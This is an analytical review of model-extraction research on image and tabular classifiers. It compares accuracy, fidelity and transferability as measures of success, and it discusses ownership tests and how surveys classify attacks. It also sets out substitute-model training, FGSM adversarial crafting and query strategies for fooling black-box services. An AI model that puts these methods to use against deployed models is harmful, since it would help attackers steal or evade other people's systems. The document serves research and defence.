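Jagielski and colleagues tested the case where the attacker knows everything about how the owner trained the target. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. Neural network training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order. They either matched each of these to the target's or let it vary, and repeated each run ten times.

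| Test inputs | Same starting weights and order | Same order only | Same starting weights only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random images | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Fidelity stayed well below 100% even when both sources of randomness matched. The only remaining difference was that graphics processors don't always carry out the same calculation identically. Matching only one source did not help. Real attackers know neither, so about 93.4% is the most fidelity they could expect from this kind of training on this task.

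That ceiling isn't universal, since the MixMatch copy of the house-number model reached 97.61%. The models in the clothing experiment were about 90% accurate. Two such models must agree on at least 80% of the test images and would agree on about 81% if their mistakes were independent, so agreement of 93% shows that they share many mistakes. Jagielski and colleagues also found that agreement was easiest to achieve on images typical of their class.

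The gap between rows matters more than the gap between columns. Copies that agree with the target on 93% of ordinary images disagree with it on roughly a third of adversarial examples and about 40% of random images. An attacker preparing adversarial examples cares about agreement on those examples (the second row), which agreement on ordinary images greatly overstates. The experiment also makes small differences between attacks hard to trust. If two methods reach 93.2% and 93.5% in one run each, the difference may come from the starting weights alone.

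### Where to measure fidelity

Tramèr and colleagues' second score, the **uniform error** (R_unif), is the share of points drawn uniformly from the input space on which the extracted model and the target disagree. They found that 10,000 points gave stable estimates.

Suppose a spam filter handles e-mails with 0 to 1,000 links and labels every e-mail with more than 100 links as spam. A copy lets those e-mails through but otherwise agrees with the filter. If one real e-mail in a thousand has more than 100 links, the copy's test error is 0.1%, and a test set of a few hundred e-mails will probably not reveal the fault. If the number of links is instead drawn uniformly from 0 to 1,000, the error is about 90%, because 900 of the 1,001 possible values are above 100.

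Either the test error or the uniform error can be larger. When Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network, the uniform error was larger with few queries and smaller with many. Which error matters depends on the claim being made. Someone who steals a spam filter to use it can ignore errors on e-mails that nobody sends, but a researcher who claims to have recovered the function cannot. For photographs, uniformly sampled inputs look like noise, so a copy can be useful without a low uniform error, which is also hard to achieve.

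*SoK*, the review of attacks that exploit explanations, similarly recommends adding uniformly sampled points to the test data when the claim is functional recovery, as Khouna and colleagues did for trees. Its reason is that a copy of a decision tree can score highly on natural test data and still lack branches that none of those inputs reach.

The attacker has a harder problem, because it may only have unsuitable inputs for testing the copy. Oliynyk and colleagues compared the fidelity an attacker would measure on its own spare data with the fidelity on the real CIFAR-10 test images. The target was the pre-trained ResNet-34, and the attacker sent 45,000 queries.

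| Attacker's data | Fidelity measured by the attacker | Fidelity on the real test images |
|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10 (other photographs of the same classes) | 83.48% | 91.76% |
| Generated images | 97.50% | 74.00% |

The generated images were too easy, so an attacker who tested its copy on them would have believed the copy was almost perfect, even though it disagreed with the target on a quarter of the real test images. The CINIC-10 photographs were harder than the real test images, so an attacker who tested on them would have underestimated its success.

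*SoK* also recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same fidelity. A final score alone does not always show the main benefit of an attack. For example, MEGEX, an attack that uses the explanations some services return, reached 81.13% accuracy with 2.5 million queries, while an earlier attack without explanations needed 20 million for the same accuracy. Researchers need to define what counts as a query, since one request for an explanation may make the service run its model many times.

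*SoK* calls for running the same attack with and without explanations, using the same data and query budget, to measure what the explanations contribute. In one such comparison, explanations raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 points on handwritten digits and up to 9.25 points on CIFAR-10.

### Equally faithful copies can treat people differently

Fidelity is an average, so two copies with the same fidelity can differ from the target on different inputs. If each agrees with the target on 95% of inputs, they may disagree with each other on as many as 10%. In *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) examined how much this matters in practice. They stole one target per dataset with each of two substitute-training attacks, then made thousands of variants of each copy by dropout, which switches off a few neurons at random. The variants represent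 the many nearly equal copies the attacker might have obtained.

Discrepancy and ambiguity both measure how much a set of model variants disagrees with a reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single variant disagrees with the reference. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant disagrees. For example, if three variants each disagree with the reference on a different one of ten loan applications, the discrepancy is 10% and the ambiguity is 30%.

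These are the results on three tasks with American census data, for variants with up to 3% dropout:

| Prediction | Fidelity to the target | Discrepancy | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly above 85% | 8% to 10% | 20% to 74% |
| Employment | About 95% | 3.8% to 5% | 28% to 65% |
| Still in the same home as a year ago | Above 94% | Close to 0% | 40% to 100% |

The high ambiguity figures depend on the number of variants, which was 5,000 at each dropout rate. If every variant departed from the reference for a different 0.02% of people, ambiguity would be 100%, although any two variants would agree on nearly everybody. The last row seems to be a case of this. Discrepancy is the more conservative measure, but 8% to 10% on income is still a lot of people. The pattern also appeared in medical images and text. On chest X-rays, fidelity was about 96% and discrepancy stayed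 below 4.35%, while ambiguity ranged from 30% to 74%.

A copy can have high fidelity and still treat a small group unfairly. Suppose 900 applicants belong to group A and 100 to group B, and the target approves half of each. The copy gives the same answers as the target for everyone in group A but rejects the 50 people in group B whom the target approved. Its fidelity is 95%. The difference between the two groups' approval rates, a measure called statistical parity, is zero for the target and 50 percentage points for the copy.

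Baltz and colleagues computed statistical parity and three similar measures for White and Black people in the census data. The measures varied considerably among the variants on the income task. The paper is less clear about the other two tasks. Its results section reports little variation for mobility and more for employment, but its discussion singles out mobility.

The study shows that a copy with high fidelity may not treat individuals or groups as the target does. It can't show that theft makes this worse than ordinary training does, because it has no comparable set of variants of the target. An owner who retrained the target from scratch would also get a model that decided some cases differently. The variants are also slightly damaged versions of one copy, and an attacker would normally use the undamaged copy. Baltz and colleagues reply that their figures are conservative, since they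 examined only variants close to one copy and gave that copy the same architecture as the target.

### Evidence that behaviour was taken

An owner who suspects a rival of copying can't compare the attack's results with and without access to the target. High agreement between the two models doesn't prove copying either, because any two accurate models agree on most inputs. Agreement on inputs that the target gets wrong is better evidence, since an independently trained model has no particular reason to give the same wrong answer.

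*Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) turns this into a simple test. The owner picks an input that the target misclassifies and sends it to the suspect model. If the suspect gives the same wrong answer, the owner treats it as stolen. This test did at least as well as the best existing methods for recognising a copy by its answers. The paper also calculates that if the owner used ordinary inputs, an innocent model that disagrees with the target on 10% of them would be cleared only 10% of the time.

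One query isn't enough, however. The ResNet copy repeated only 21% of its target's mistakes, so a single query would miss it about 79% of the time. Ten queries would raise the chance of at least one match to about 91%, but a model that wasn't a copy and happened to share 5% of the mistakes would also match at least once about 40% of the time. The owner would do better to test many mistakes and compare the number of matches with the number for models that certainly aren't copies.

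*Are You Stealing My Model?* (2022) uses such models to choose the questions. It keeps the owner's training examples that the target gets wrong but that unrelated models trained on the same data get right. This removes examples that are difficult or mislabelled, which any model might get wrong in the same way.

Such evidence can easily fail because of the choice of comparison models. *Holmes* (2025) examined dataset inference, another test of ownership, on three image classifiers adapted to different datasets. None was a copy of another, yet the test identified both VGG16 models as stolen from the ResNet-18 model, and the ResNet-18 model as stolen from one of the VGG16 models. Earlier work had found that the test made the same kind of error on models trained from scratch on similar data.

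Shared starting weights may also lead models to make the same mistakes. In Oliynyk and colleagues' experiments, copies repeated more of the target's mistakes when both models had started from ImageNet weights, or both from scratch, than when their starting points differed. Two companies that adapt the same public model might therefore share mistakes without either having queried the other. Convincing evidence of copying requires the suspect to repeat clearly more of the target's mistakes than do independent models that share its starting weights and have similar training data and accuracy.

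## Is transferability a goal or a test of similarity?

Mistakes that a copy shares with its target can help an owner prove theft, but they can also help an attacker, who can find altered inputs that fool the copy and try them on the target. Transferability is the share of these inputs that also fool the target. It can measure how often the attacker can make the target fail, or how similar the two models are.

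### Stealing a model in order to fool it

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) trained a copy only to fool the target. They assumed an attacker who sees only the target's labels and has no large labelled dataset. Their main target was a classifier of handwritten digits that the company MetaMind had trained automatically on data the researchers uploaded. It was 94.97% accurate, and they didn't know its architecture.

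In one version of the attack, the attackers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had MetaMind's model label them, and trained a small substitute network on those labels. For each image, they shifted every pixel by 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the direction that most changed the substitute's score for the image's label, then sent the new image to MetaMind for labelling. Each round doubled the collection, giving 6,400 labelled images after six rounds.

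To fool the target, they used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(g),

where g holds the slope of the substitute's loss for each pixel and ε is the most that any pixel may move. With ε = 0.3, MetaMind's model misclassified 78.72% of 10,000 altered test images, although the substitute itself was only 67.00% accurate. A substitute that started from 150 real test images was 81.20% accurate and raised the rate to 84.24%. They also attacked models on Amazon's and Google's platforms, using logistic regressions trained with 800 queries, and reached 96.19% and 88.94%. These rates seem to include images that the target already got wrong, which for Amazon's model was about 8% of the test set.

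Papernot and colleagues conclude that a substitute's accuracy and its transferability are not strongly correlated, because in their traffic-sign experiment a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, two with 71.42%. But across the nine substitutes they compared on digits, the correlation between accuracy and transferability is about 0.88. Adversarial examples made with an inaccurate substitute can still fool the target, but those made with a more accurate one usually did better.

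### Adversarial examples as a probe

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that the boundaries of different models lie closer to each other than to the data. A change that moves an image across one model's boundary will therefore often move it across another's. If this is right, a tester can use transferability to judge how close two models' boundaries are.

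Owners who suspect theft use adversarial examples to test whether another model is similar to theirs. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (2023) describes fingerprinting methods that create adversarial examples specific to the owner's model and count a suspect model as similar if it gives the same answers to them. ModelDiff, a method discussed in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), measures the distance between a model's outputs on an input and on its adversarial version. It repeats this for many inputs and compares the two models' lists of distances.

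Some researchers treat transferability as both a goal and a test. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) list transferable adversarial examples among the attacker's goals. Later, when they choose ε, they say that creating such examples "simply serves as a way to evaluate" extraction.

The spam filter illustrates the boundary explanation. It flags an e-mail when x₁ + 2x₂ − 3 is above zero, where x₁ counts links and x₂ counts capitalised words. Suppose a copy uses x₁ + x₂ − 4 instead. Both models label an e-mail with four links and four capitalised words as spam. Both scores rise with both features, so FGSM reduces each feature by the same amount. If it removes two of each, the copy's score is 0 and the filter's is 3, so the e-mail gets past only the copy. If it removes three of each, the scores are −2 and 0, and the e-mail gets past both. Whether the attack transfers between the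 same two models therefore depends on whether the attacker may remove two of each or three.

Now suppose the attacker works on the filter instead. The attacker must remove three of each to fool it, and this always fools the copy too. For this e-mail, examples transfer from the filter to the copy, but not always in the other direction. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports this asymmetry as an objection to the boundary explanation, since similarity should be the same in both directions. The spam example suggests that the explanation is incomplete rather than wrong. Transfer also depends on how far the input is from each boundary, and that distance can differ between two similar models.

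### Settings unrelated to the theft

Papernot and colleagues report that examples from one substitute fooled the target 22.35% of the time with ε = 0.25 and 85.22% of the time with ε = 0.5. In a 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues compared the settings of 12 papers that report transferability. The limits on how much an input could be altered ranged from 0.01 to 0.9, and the papers used four different methods between them to craft the examples. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that these settings may affect the scores more than the stealing method does.

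The crafting method matters even when ε is fixed. Juuti and colleagues copied a digit classifier with Papernot's attack and 102,400 queries, then altered images in four ways, always with a limit of 64/255:

| Method | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 7.5% | 1.0% |
| FGSM (one step) | 24.4% | 8.3% |
| I-FGSM (11 smaller steps) | 57.4% | 12.2% |
| MI-FGSM (11 steps, each influenced by earlier ones) | 40.6% | 17.0% |

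An **untargeted** example succeeds if the target gives any answer other than its original one. A **targeted** example succeeds only if the target gives the answer the attacker chose, such as reading a stop sign as a yield sign. The two are the same for a model with two classes, such as the spam filter. With more classes, targeted transfer is harder because the copy has to reproduce which class lies on the other side of each part of the boundary. I-FGSM does best on untargeted transfer and MI-FGSM on targeted transfer, though MI-FGSM's lead is about as large as the variation between runs.

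Untargeted transfer can also be too easy to be a good test of similarity. On traffic signs, every untargeted adversarial example made with one of Juuti and colleagues' substitutes fooled the target, although the substitute scored only 0.396 out of 1 for agreement with the target on test images. They average agreement over classes, so rare signs count as much as common ones. The 100% transfer rate is useful to an attacker, but it doesn't distinguish this poor copy from a good one.

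### What to divide by

In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues print this formula:

Transferability = (1/N) · Σ 1[f̂(x′ᵢ) ≠ f̂(xᵢ) ⟹ f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(x′ᵢ)].

The last part is never true because it compares the target's answer with itself. It should read f(x′ᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ), meaning the alteration changed the target's answer. The arrow means "if … then", and in logic an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its first half is false.

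Suppose an attacker alters 100 images. Of these, 40 fool the substitute, and 30 of those 40 also fool the target. The conditional rate is 30/40, or 75%. If N is 100, the corrected formula counts those 30 and also the 60 that failed to fool the substitute, which gives 90%. A substitute that no alteration could fool would score 100%. Oliynyk and colleagues avoid this problem by defining x′ᵢ as an example that already fools the substitute, so N is 40 and the result is 75%.

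Papernot and colleagues instead divide the target's failures by the number of attempts, whether or not the substitute failed too. If six of the other 60 images also fooled the target, their rate would be 36%. The choice matters little when almost every attempt fools the substitute. Otherwise the two rates measure different things, and an attacker who sends all 100 images cares about the 36%.

An experiment by Papernot and colleagues shows why the 36% figure would be a poor test of similarity. They trained a target on adversarial examples made with ε = 0.15 to harden it, then attacked it with ε = 0.3. Examples made directly on the target fooled it 10.12% of the time, while examples made on a substitute fooled it 38.54% of the time. They explain that this kind of training hides the slopes that FGSM relies on, while the substitute still has useful ones. A perfect copy would have the same slopes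 as the target, so its examples would succeed only 10.12% of the time, and this measure would rank it below the imperfect substitute.

The conditional rate doesn't have this problem, because every example that fools a perfect copy also fools the target. The imperfect copy would score at most about 41%, since 94.91% of the examples fooled it.

### Models that nobody copied

An exact copy should score 100% on transferability, and Jagielski and colleagues found that the digit classifiers they had recovered did. They made adversarial examples on the copies with projected gradient descent, which changes an input in many small steps (here 20) and keeps the total change within a limit (here 0.1). All the examples transferred, even for the largest copy, whose fidelity was slightly below 100%, so fidelity showed a difference that transferability did not.

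High transferability also doesn't show that the attacker learned anything from the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies attackers who send the target no queries and make their adversarial examples on another model. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), such an attacker relies partly on luck, and training that other model to mimic the target improves the odds.

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, measured how often adversarial examples transfer between models when none is a copy of another. They trained 60 detectors of manipulated face images, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pre-training and five sets of training data, and tested the examples made on each detector against all the others. They counted only images that the target had classified correctly before they were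 altered. The average success rate was 7.21% with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and 19.52% with CW-EOT, which makes examples that survive small shifts and rotations.

The rate varies widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. With AutoAttack, sharing an architecture raised it by 22.34 percentage points. With CW-EOT, sharing the pre-training raised it by 21.25 points and sharing the training data by 19.03 points. Extraction experiments often give the substitute the target's architecture or similar data, so some of the transfer they report would probably have happened without querying the target.

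Mamede and colleagues also calculated the rate an attacker could achieve by always having the best available source for each image. It was 64.48%, even without sources that shared the target's architecture or had all its training data. That is an upper bound, because a real attacker wouldn't know in advance which example would work. A source's own resistance to attack may not help much in choosing one. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) found no consistent link between that resistance and transferability, though it compared only ten source models.

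As with accuracy and fidelity, measuring what the theft contributed requires a baseline. Here, that is the same model trained without the target's answers and tested with the same crafting method and limit. *CITED* (2026), which proposes a way to prove ownership, has a suitable design, comparing 15 substitutes with 15 models that use the same five architectures but never query the target. *Army of Thieves* (2023) reports transferability of 52% to 60% for copies with high accuracy and agreement whose architecture differed from the target's. It concludes that these copies had not captured the target's decision boundaries. That may be right, but without a baseline it is hard to tell whether the copies were closer to the target than independent models would have been.

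### Targets that change their answers

All these measures assume that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. That may not be true of a spiking neural network, in which neurons pass information as brief pulses. Under a common scheme called rate encoding, a pixel's brightness sets its chance of producing a pulse at each time step, so two identical queries can return different labels.

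Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, point out that a copy can agree with the target only to a limited extent when the target gives different labels to the same input. If the target labels an image "7" on 60% of occasions and "1" on the other 40%, a copy does best by always answering "7", which matches a single reply 60% of the time. They call the average of this maximum the output consistency. On random inputs it was 0.636 for a digit classifier and 0.547 for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

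Four attacks were run on spiking and conventional targets for three datasets. On random inputs, agreement with the spiking targets was on average 0.191 lower than with the conventional ones. Dividing each spiking score by the target's output consistency shrank the gap to 0.039. Most of the apparent resistance came from random answers that no copy could have matched.

Randomness can also inflate untargeted transfer. Moshruba and Parsa compare one answer to the original image with one answer to the altered image. For the image with a 60/40 split, two answers to the unaltered image would differ 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The CIFAR-10 target's output consistency on ordinary test images was 0.809. If each image's answers were split between only two classes, randomness alone would change up to 2 × 0.809 × 0.191, or 31%, of them. Two of the four attacks on this target had untargeted transfer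 of 30.6% and 30.1%, so randomness may account for most of both scores. Moshruba and Parsa warn that their method may overstate untargeted transfer. Querying each unaltered image twice would show how often the answer changes by chance.

But noise can also hide transfer, because the attacker trains the copy on unreliable labels. On the digit classifier, Moshruba and Parsa tested an attacker who sends each image five times and keeps the most common answer. With the same total number of queries, the copy learned from at most a fifth as many images.

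| Target and attacker | Agreement on test images | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, one query per image | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Spiking, one query per image | 90.3% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| Spiking, five queries per image | 90.2% | 63.6% | 12.0% |

Repeating the queries raised targeted transfer to the spiking target to the level seen with the conventional target, but barely changed agreement on test images. The remaining gap in agreement may be partly because the substitute had the same architecture as the conventional target but not the spiking one.

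### When transferability marks a separate category

In one respect, targeted transfer is fidelity on unusual inputs. If an example makes the copy answer "yield", it transfers when the target also answers "yield", so the conditional rate is the share of these examples on which the two models agree. This fits Jagielski and colleagues' definition of fidelity, with altered images as the chosen distribution. Untargeted transfer is looser because the models don't have to agree. If both originally answered "7", an altered image that makes the copy answer "1" and the target answer "9" still transfers. A different formula is not enough reason to give either version its own category.

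The case for a separate category rests on how attackers behave. Juuti and colleagues' results on traffic signs, with about 110,000 queries per attack, show that the two aims can call for different methods:

| Attack | Agreement score on test images | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| T-RND (moves images towards randomly chosen classes) | 47.6% | 84.8% |
| COLOR (shifts the colours at random) | 62.5% | 27.5% |

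An attacker who wants to use the copy would choose COLOR, and one who wants to fool the target would choose T-RND. COLOR does worse than Papernot's attack on targeted transfer, although COLOR's copy agrees with the target far more often. The two aims differ in more than how the copy is scored, because they affect which queries the attacker sends.

Attacks like Papernot's therefore belong in their own category when their designers choose the queries and training to fool the target, and accept a copy that may not be useful for anything else. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues separate out such attacks by excluding papers that address only transferability, because these papers have a different purpose and often don't measure how well the copy performs the target's task.

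Jagielski and colleagues set out to recover the target's function and used adversarial examples to check the result, so their 100% transfer rate doesn't put their attack in this category. When an attack does aim to fool the target, extraction helps only if adversarial examples made on the substitute transfer more often than those made on a similar model trained without querying the target.

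## Does the success measure decide the category?

Attacks that aim to fool their target differ from other attacks mainly in how their designers build them, and the formula for transferability has little to do with that difference. The other categories raise the same issue. Suppose two researchers run an identical attack on the spam filter, and one publishes the copy's accuracy while the other publishes its fidelity. Sorting by success measure puts the two attacks in different groups, sorting by what the attacker wanted requires asking why each researcher ran the attack, and sorting by what the attack delivers puts both in the same group.

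### Measure, intention or delivery

The success measure is easier to check than the researchers' intentions, because researchers report it. They often leave their intentions unstated, and two readers may guess differently. A paper that reports only accuracy hasn't shown that its copy repeats the target's mistakes, so it isn't proof that such copying works. Jagielski and colleagues define each goal for a copy as a condition on its outputs, so an attacker who pursues fidelity is by definition trying to raise the fidelity score.

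Sorting by intention makes sense because the same copy can be a success for one attacker and a failure for another. In their 2023 survey, Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack by Aarts and colleagues, who train a copy only to a certain level. The copy answers queries when it is confident, and the attacker forwards the rest to the target and pays for its answers. An attacker who wants to run a rival service can profit this way, but for one who wants to study the target's decisions offline, the copy is unfinished. Sorting by intention also covers failed attacks, since the attacker's goal is the same whether or not the attack succeeds.

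The argument for sorting by **delivery**, however, is that the owner's loss depends on what the attacker obtains, for example the weights, and not on the attacker's motive or on scores computed afterwards. This rule also covers attacks that produce no copy of the model, such as the theft of a regularisation strength.

One difficulty with classifying attacks by success measure is that researchers choose their measures partly out of habit. Classifying by intention is ambiguous because the researcher who publishes an attack seldom wants what the imagined attacker wants. Classifying by what the attack delivers leaves out attacks that deliver nothing, and it puts every copy in one large group.

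### Two rules in one survey

Oliynyk and colleagues use two of these rules in their 2023 survey. They separate attacks on parameters, training hyperparameters, architecture and behaviour by what the method delivers, whatever the researchers call it. They then divide behaviour stealing by the reported measure. This makes sense because every attack in that group delivers the same kind of thing, a trained model that answers queries.

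They call the resulting subgroups goals, which treats the published measure as evidence of what the attacker wanted. This evidence is weak because a paper gets into a subgroup by reporting a measure, whatever the score. The survey's "prediction consistency" group includes an attack on an image classifier in which the copy matched the classifier's predictions on as little as 47.64% of inputs. Its "level of effectiveness" group includes a copy with 10.47% accuracy.

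None of the usual measures applies to an attack by He and colleagues, which works out whether two nodes in a graph are connected. The survey reports its success as an AUC of 0.958 to 0.999, which is the probability that the attack scores a connected pair higher than an unconnected one. The survey still lists the attack under level of effectiveness, although knowing that two nodes are connected doesn't let anyone do what the target model does. The attack steals a fact about the data, so if attacks are classified by what they obtain, it belongs outside the scheme.

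### Weights that nobody compared

The copy with 10.47% accuracy comes from Roberts, Prabhu and McAteer (2019), in *Model Weight Theft With Just Noise Inputs*. They generated 600,000 images in which each pixel was randomly black or white, sent them to a small image classifier, and recorded its probabilities. They then trained a new network on these probabilities, using the target's architecture but removing dropout to encourage a close fit. They describe this as stealing the weights.

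They ran the attack on four image datasets and reported the accuracy of both models. The two models' accuracies on the same test images limit how often the models can agree, so the last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Images | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Fidelity must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.03% | 95.93% | 94.96% and 96.90% |
| Classical Japanese characters | 94.79% | 81.18% | 75.97% and 86.39% |
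| Clothing | 92.16% | 75.31% | 67.47% and 83.15% |
| Letters in different typefaces | 88.62% | 10.47% | 0% and 21.85% |

Roberts and colleagues never compared the new weights with the old ones, but their accuracy scores are enough to reject the claim that they stole the weights. A network with the target's weights would recognise 88.62% of the letters, but theirs answered "e" for the great majority of them. Even the digit copy is about three points less accurate than its target, so it can't compute the same function or have the same weights. Equal accuracy wouldn't have proved that the weights matched. Oliynyk and colleagues reclassified the attack as behaviour stealing because of its method, and the results support them.

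This attack is hard to classify by intention because the imagined attacker wants weights, while Roberts and colleagues use the attack to study datasets, which is neither theft nor reconnaissance. They say they aren't arguing that the scenario is realistic or presenting a new attack. They propose measuring a dataset's complexity by dividing the copy's accuracy by the target's, which gives 0.97 for the digits and 0.12 for the letters.

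The table also shows that reporting one more number can change a paper's category under the measure rule. Anyone can already work out that the two digit classifiers in Roberts and colleagues' paper agreed between 94.96% and 96.90% of the time. If the paper had reported the exact figure, Oliynyk and colleagues would have listed it under prediction consistency as well as level of effectiveness, even though the queries, the training and the copy would have been the same.

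### Weights scored by accuracy

Batina and colleagues estimated a neural network's secret weights by measuring the electromagnetic signals from a small processor while it multiplied the weights by known inputs. For each weight, they tried many candidate values, predicted the signal each would cause, and kept the one that best matched the measurement. On a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 200 neurons, the target's accuracy was 98.16% and the copy's was 98.15%.

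If the measure decided the category, these figures would make the attack a theft of behaviour, aimed at reaching the same level of effectiveness as the target model. Oliynyk and colleagues list it under architecture and parameters, and mark the architecture as fully recovered and the parameters as partly recovered. Jagielski and colleagues call it functionally equivalent extraction. Batina and colleagues describe an attacker who might want to steal intellectual property, which Jagielski and colleagues would call theft and associate with accuracy. The attack could therefore plausibly belong to at least three categories, depending on the classification rule.

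Classifying the attack by what it delivers gives the most convincing answer, since the method finds the weights one by one and trains nothing. The two accuracies alone would be poor evidence for this, because networks with those accuracies could disagree on anywhere from one to 369 of the 10,000 test images. The better evidence is that the recovered weights differed from the real ones by 0.0025 on average, a figure Batina and colleagues give in passing.

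Adding a fidelity score to a paper moves it into the prediction consistency group, whether the score is 20% or 99%. Comparing weights can also change an attack's category, as it might for the neural network that Tramèr and colleagues copied, but in that case the category depends on the result of the comparison.

### When the goal changes the method

Hu and Pang (2021), in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks*, changed the attack itself when they changed the goal. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The owner normally deploys only the generator. Since it returns images, not labels, the attacker can't measure success by counting correct answers or agreements with the original model.

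Hu and Pang use the Fréchet inception distance (FID) instead. An image-recognition network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the FID compares the averages and the spread of those numbers in two collections of pictures. With only one number per picture it would be

FID = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the average and σ the standard deviation. Lower is closer. Suppose that μ is 10 for the real photographs and 12 for the target's pictures, with the same spread. A copy with an average of 12 is at distance 0 from the target and 4 from the photographs. A copy with an average of 10 is at distance 4 from the target and 0 from the photographs. An attacker has to decide which of them is better, as with Copies A and B of the spam filter.

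An attacker who wants to match the target can collect the target's pictures and train a new GAN on them. With 50,000 pictures from a generator of faces, the best copy had an FID of 1.02 from the target. Its FID from the real photographs was 4.93, compared with 3.40 for the target. Sending 90,000 queries reduced that distance only to 4.44. The target has learned its training data imperfectly, and a copy trained on the target's pictures learns the imperfections too.

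Hu and Pang therefore designed other attacks to get closer to the real photographs. In one, the attacker also has some of the training photographs and continues training the copy on them. For another pair of models, this reduced the FID between the copy's pictures and the photographs from 17.32 to 11.04 with 10% of the training data and to 7.89 with 30%, almost as good as the target's own 7.60. In a stronger version, the attacker also has the target's discriminator and uses it to filter out the less realistic pictures before training.

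This is good evidence for sorting by intention. The two goals required different ingredients, so a reader could tell them apart even if Hu and Pang had published no scores. The scores wouldn't separate the attacks, because Hu and Pang report both distances for the plain query attack. Oliynyk and colleagues list the paper in both behaviour groups. But the attacks also differ in what the attacker knows, so someone could equally sort them by knowledge instead of goals.

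Another problem with relying on the measure is that the attacker in this experiment can't track progress towards its own goal. Without the full training set, it can't calculate the copy's distance from that set, so Hu and Pang instead chose the version of the copy closest to the target and then reported that version's distance from the photographs.

The names of the measures are also inconsistent. Hu and Pang call closeness to the target "accuracy" and closeness to the training data "fidelity", whereas for classifiers, closeness to the target is called fidelity. Hu and Pang may have swapped the names later. The abstract of the published version, *Stealing Machine Learning Models* (2021), mentions fidelity before accuracy, while the earlier version has the opposite order. The 2023 survey also assigns the filtering step to accuracy extraction, while the earlier version uses it for fidelity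 extraction. If they did swap the names, anyone classifying attacks by the name of the measure would have to swap the attacks' categories too.

### What 47 papers report

For their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on stealing model behaviour and examined the 47 that attack image classifiers. They recorded the measures in each paper as indicators of its goal. No measure appears in all 47 papers, though accuracy is the most common, and fidelity is often missing.

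Few of the papers define what the attacker knows, can do and wants, so Oliynyk and colleagues worked out most of this from the experiments, but some details were missing. Only seven papers mention whether the target started from pre-trained weights, and only 18 mention it for the substitute, although a pre-trained substitute can do much better than one trained from scratch.

The review then groups the attacks into 24 combinations of what the attacker knows. Only attacks in the same combination can be compared fairly. More than half of the combinations contain at most three papers, while three contain nearly ten each. The review doesn't group attacks by success measure, because researchers can calculate a missing score later.

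This use of measures differs from the one in 2023. The survey uses the reported measure to decide which group a behaviour-stealing paper belongs to, while the review treats it as a result that the paper should have included. The review's approach is better because it treats missing scores as gaps in the evidence, whereas the survey treats them as differences between attacks.

The main advice on scoring is to report both accuracy and fidelity. Accuracy means little unless the paper also gives the target's. A copy with 75% accuracy is excellent if the target has 76% and poor if it has 98%. Fidelity has the target built in. Oliynyk and colleagues also recommend the following:

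- leaving a standard test set intact, because an attack that uses part of it as the attacker's data becomes hard to compare with earlier ones
- choosing earlier attacks with the same assumptions about knowledge as points of comparison
- testing each new component of an attack by running the attack without it
- borrowing established methods from research on adversarial examples when measuring transferability

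The 2023 survey already recommended measuring both accuracy and fidelity, and also transferability for a fuller analysis. If all researchers followed this advice, every new paper on behaviour stealing would fall into both of the survey's groups, so the grouping would no longer distinguish between such papers.

The review leaves out side-channel attacks and papers that measure only transferability, and some of its groupings depend on judgement. When researchers trained the target on one half of a dataset and the copy on the other, Oliynyk and colleagues counted the attacker's half as original data, though they accept that it could be classed as similar data from the same problem domain. They also counted an attack as data-free if it trained the copy only on generated images, even when the image generator had been trained on real ones. They present both decisions as suggestions.

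Its advice is also hard to follow in some settings. A researcher who attacks a live commercial service may be unable to calculate the copy's accuracy on the owner's task. For models that predict a vehicle's path, an error is a distance in metres, so both measures need new definitions.

An attacker may also want to copy only part of the target's behaviour. The review describes work by Okada and colleagues, who copied an image classifier for a chosen subset of its classes. With the same number of queries, they got higher scores than when they copied all the classes. The right test for such a copy uses only images from the chosen classes, because a successful attack could still have low accuracy and fidelity on the full test set.

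### Are the categories arbitrary?

The 2023 survey's division of behaviour stealing reflects authors' reporting habits more than differences between attacks. The same copied model can be in one group or two, depending on which measures are reported for it. Oliynyk and colleagues also apply this rule inconsistently. They estimate the fidelity of Aarts and colleagues' attack at 100% and give no accuracy for it, yet list it only under level of effectiveness.

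Sorting more than a hundred papers by success measure was understandable, because most authors didn't state a goal but did report a measure. The groups work reasonably well as an index for readers looking for papers with evidence about accuracy or about agreement.

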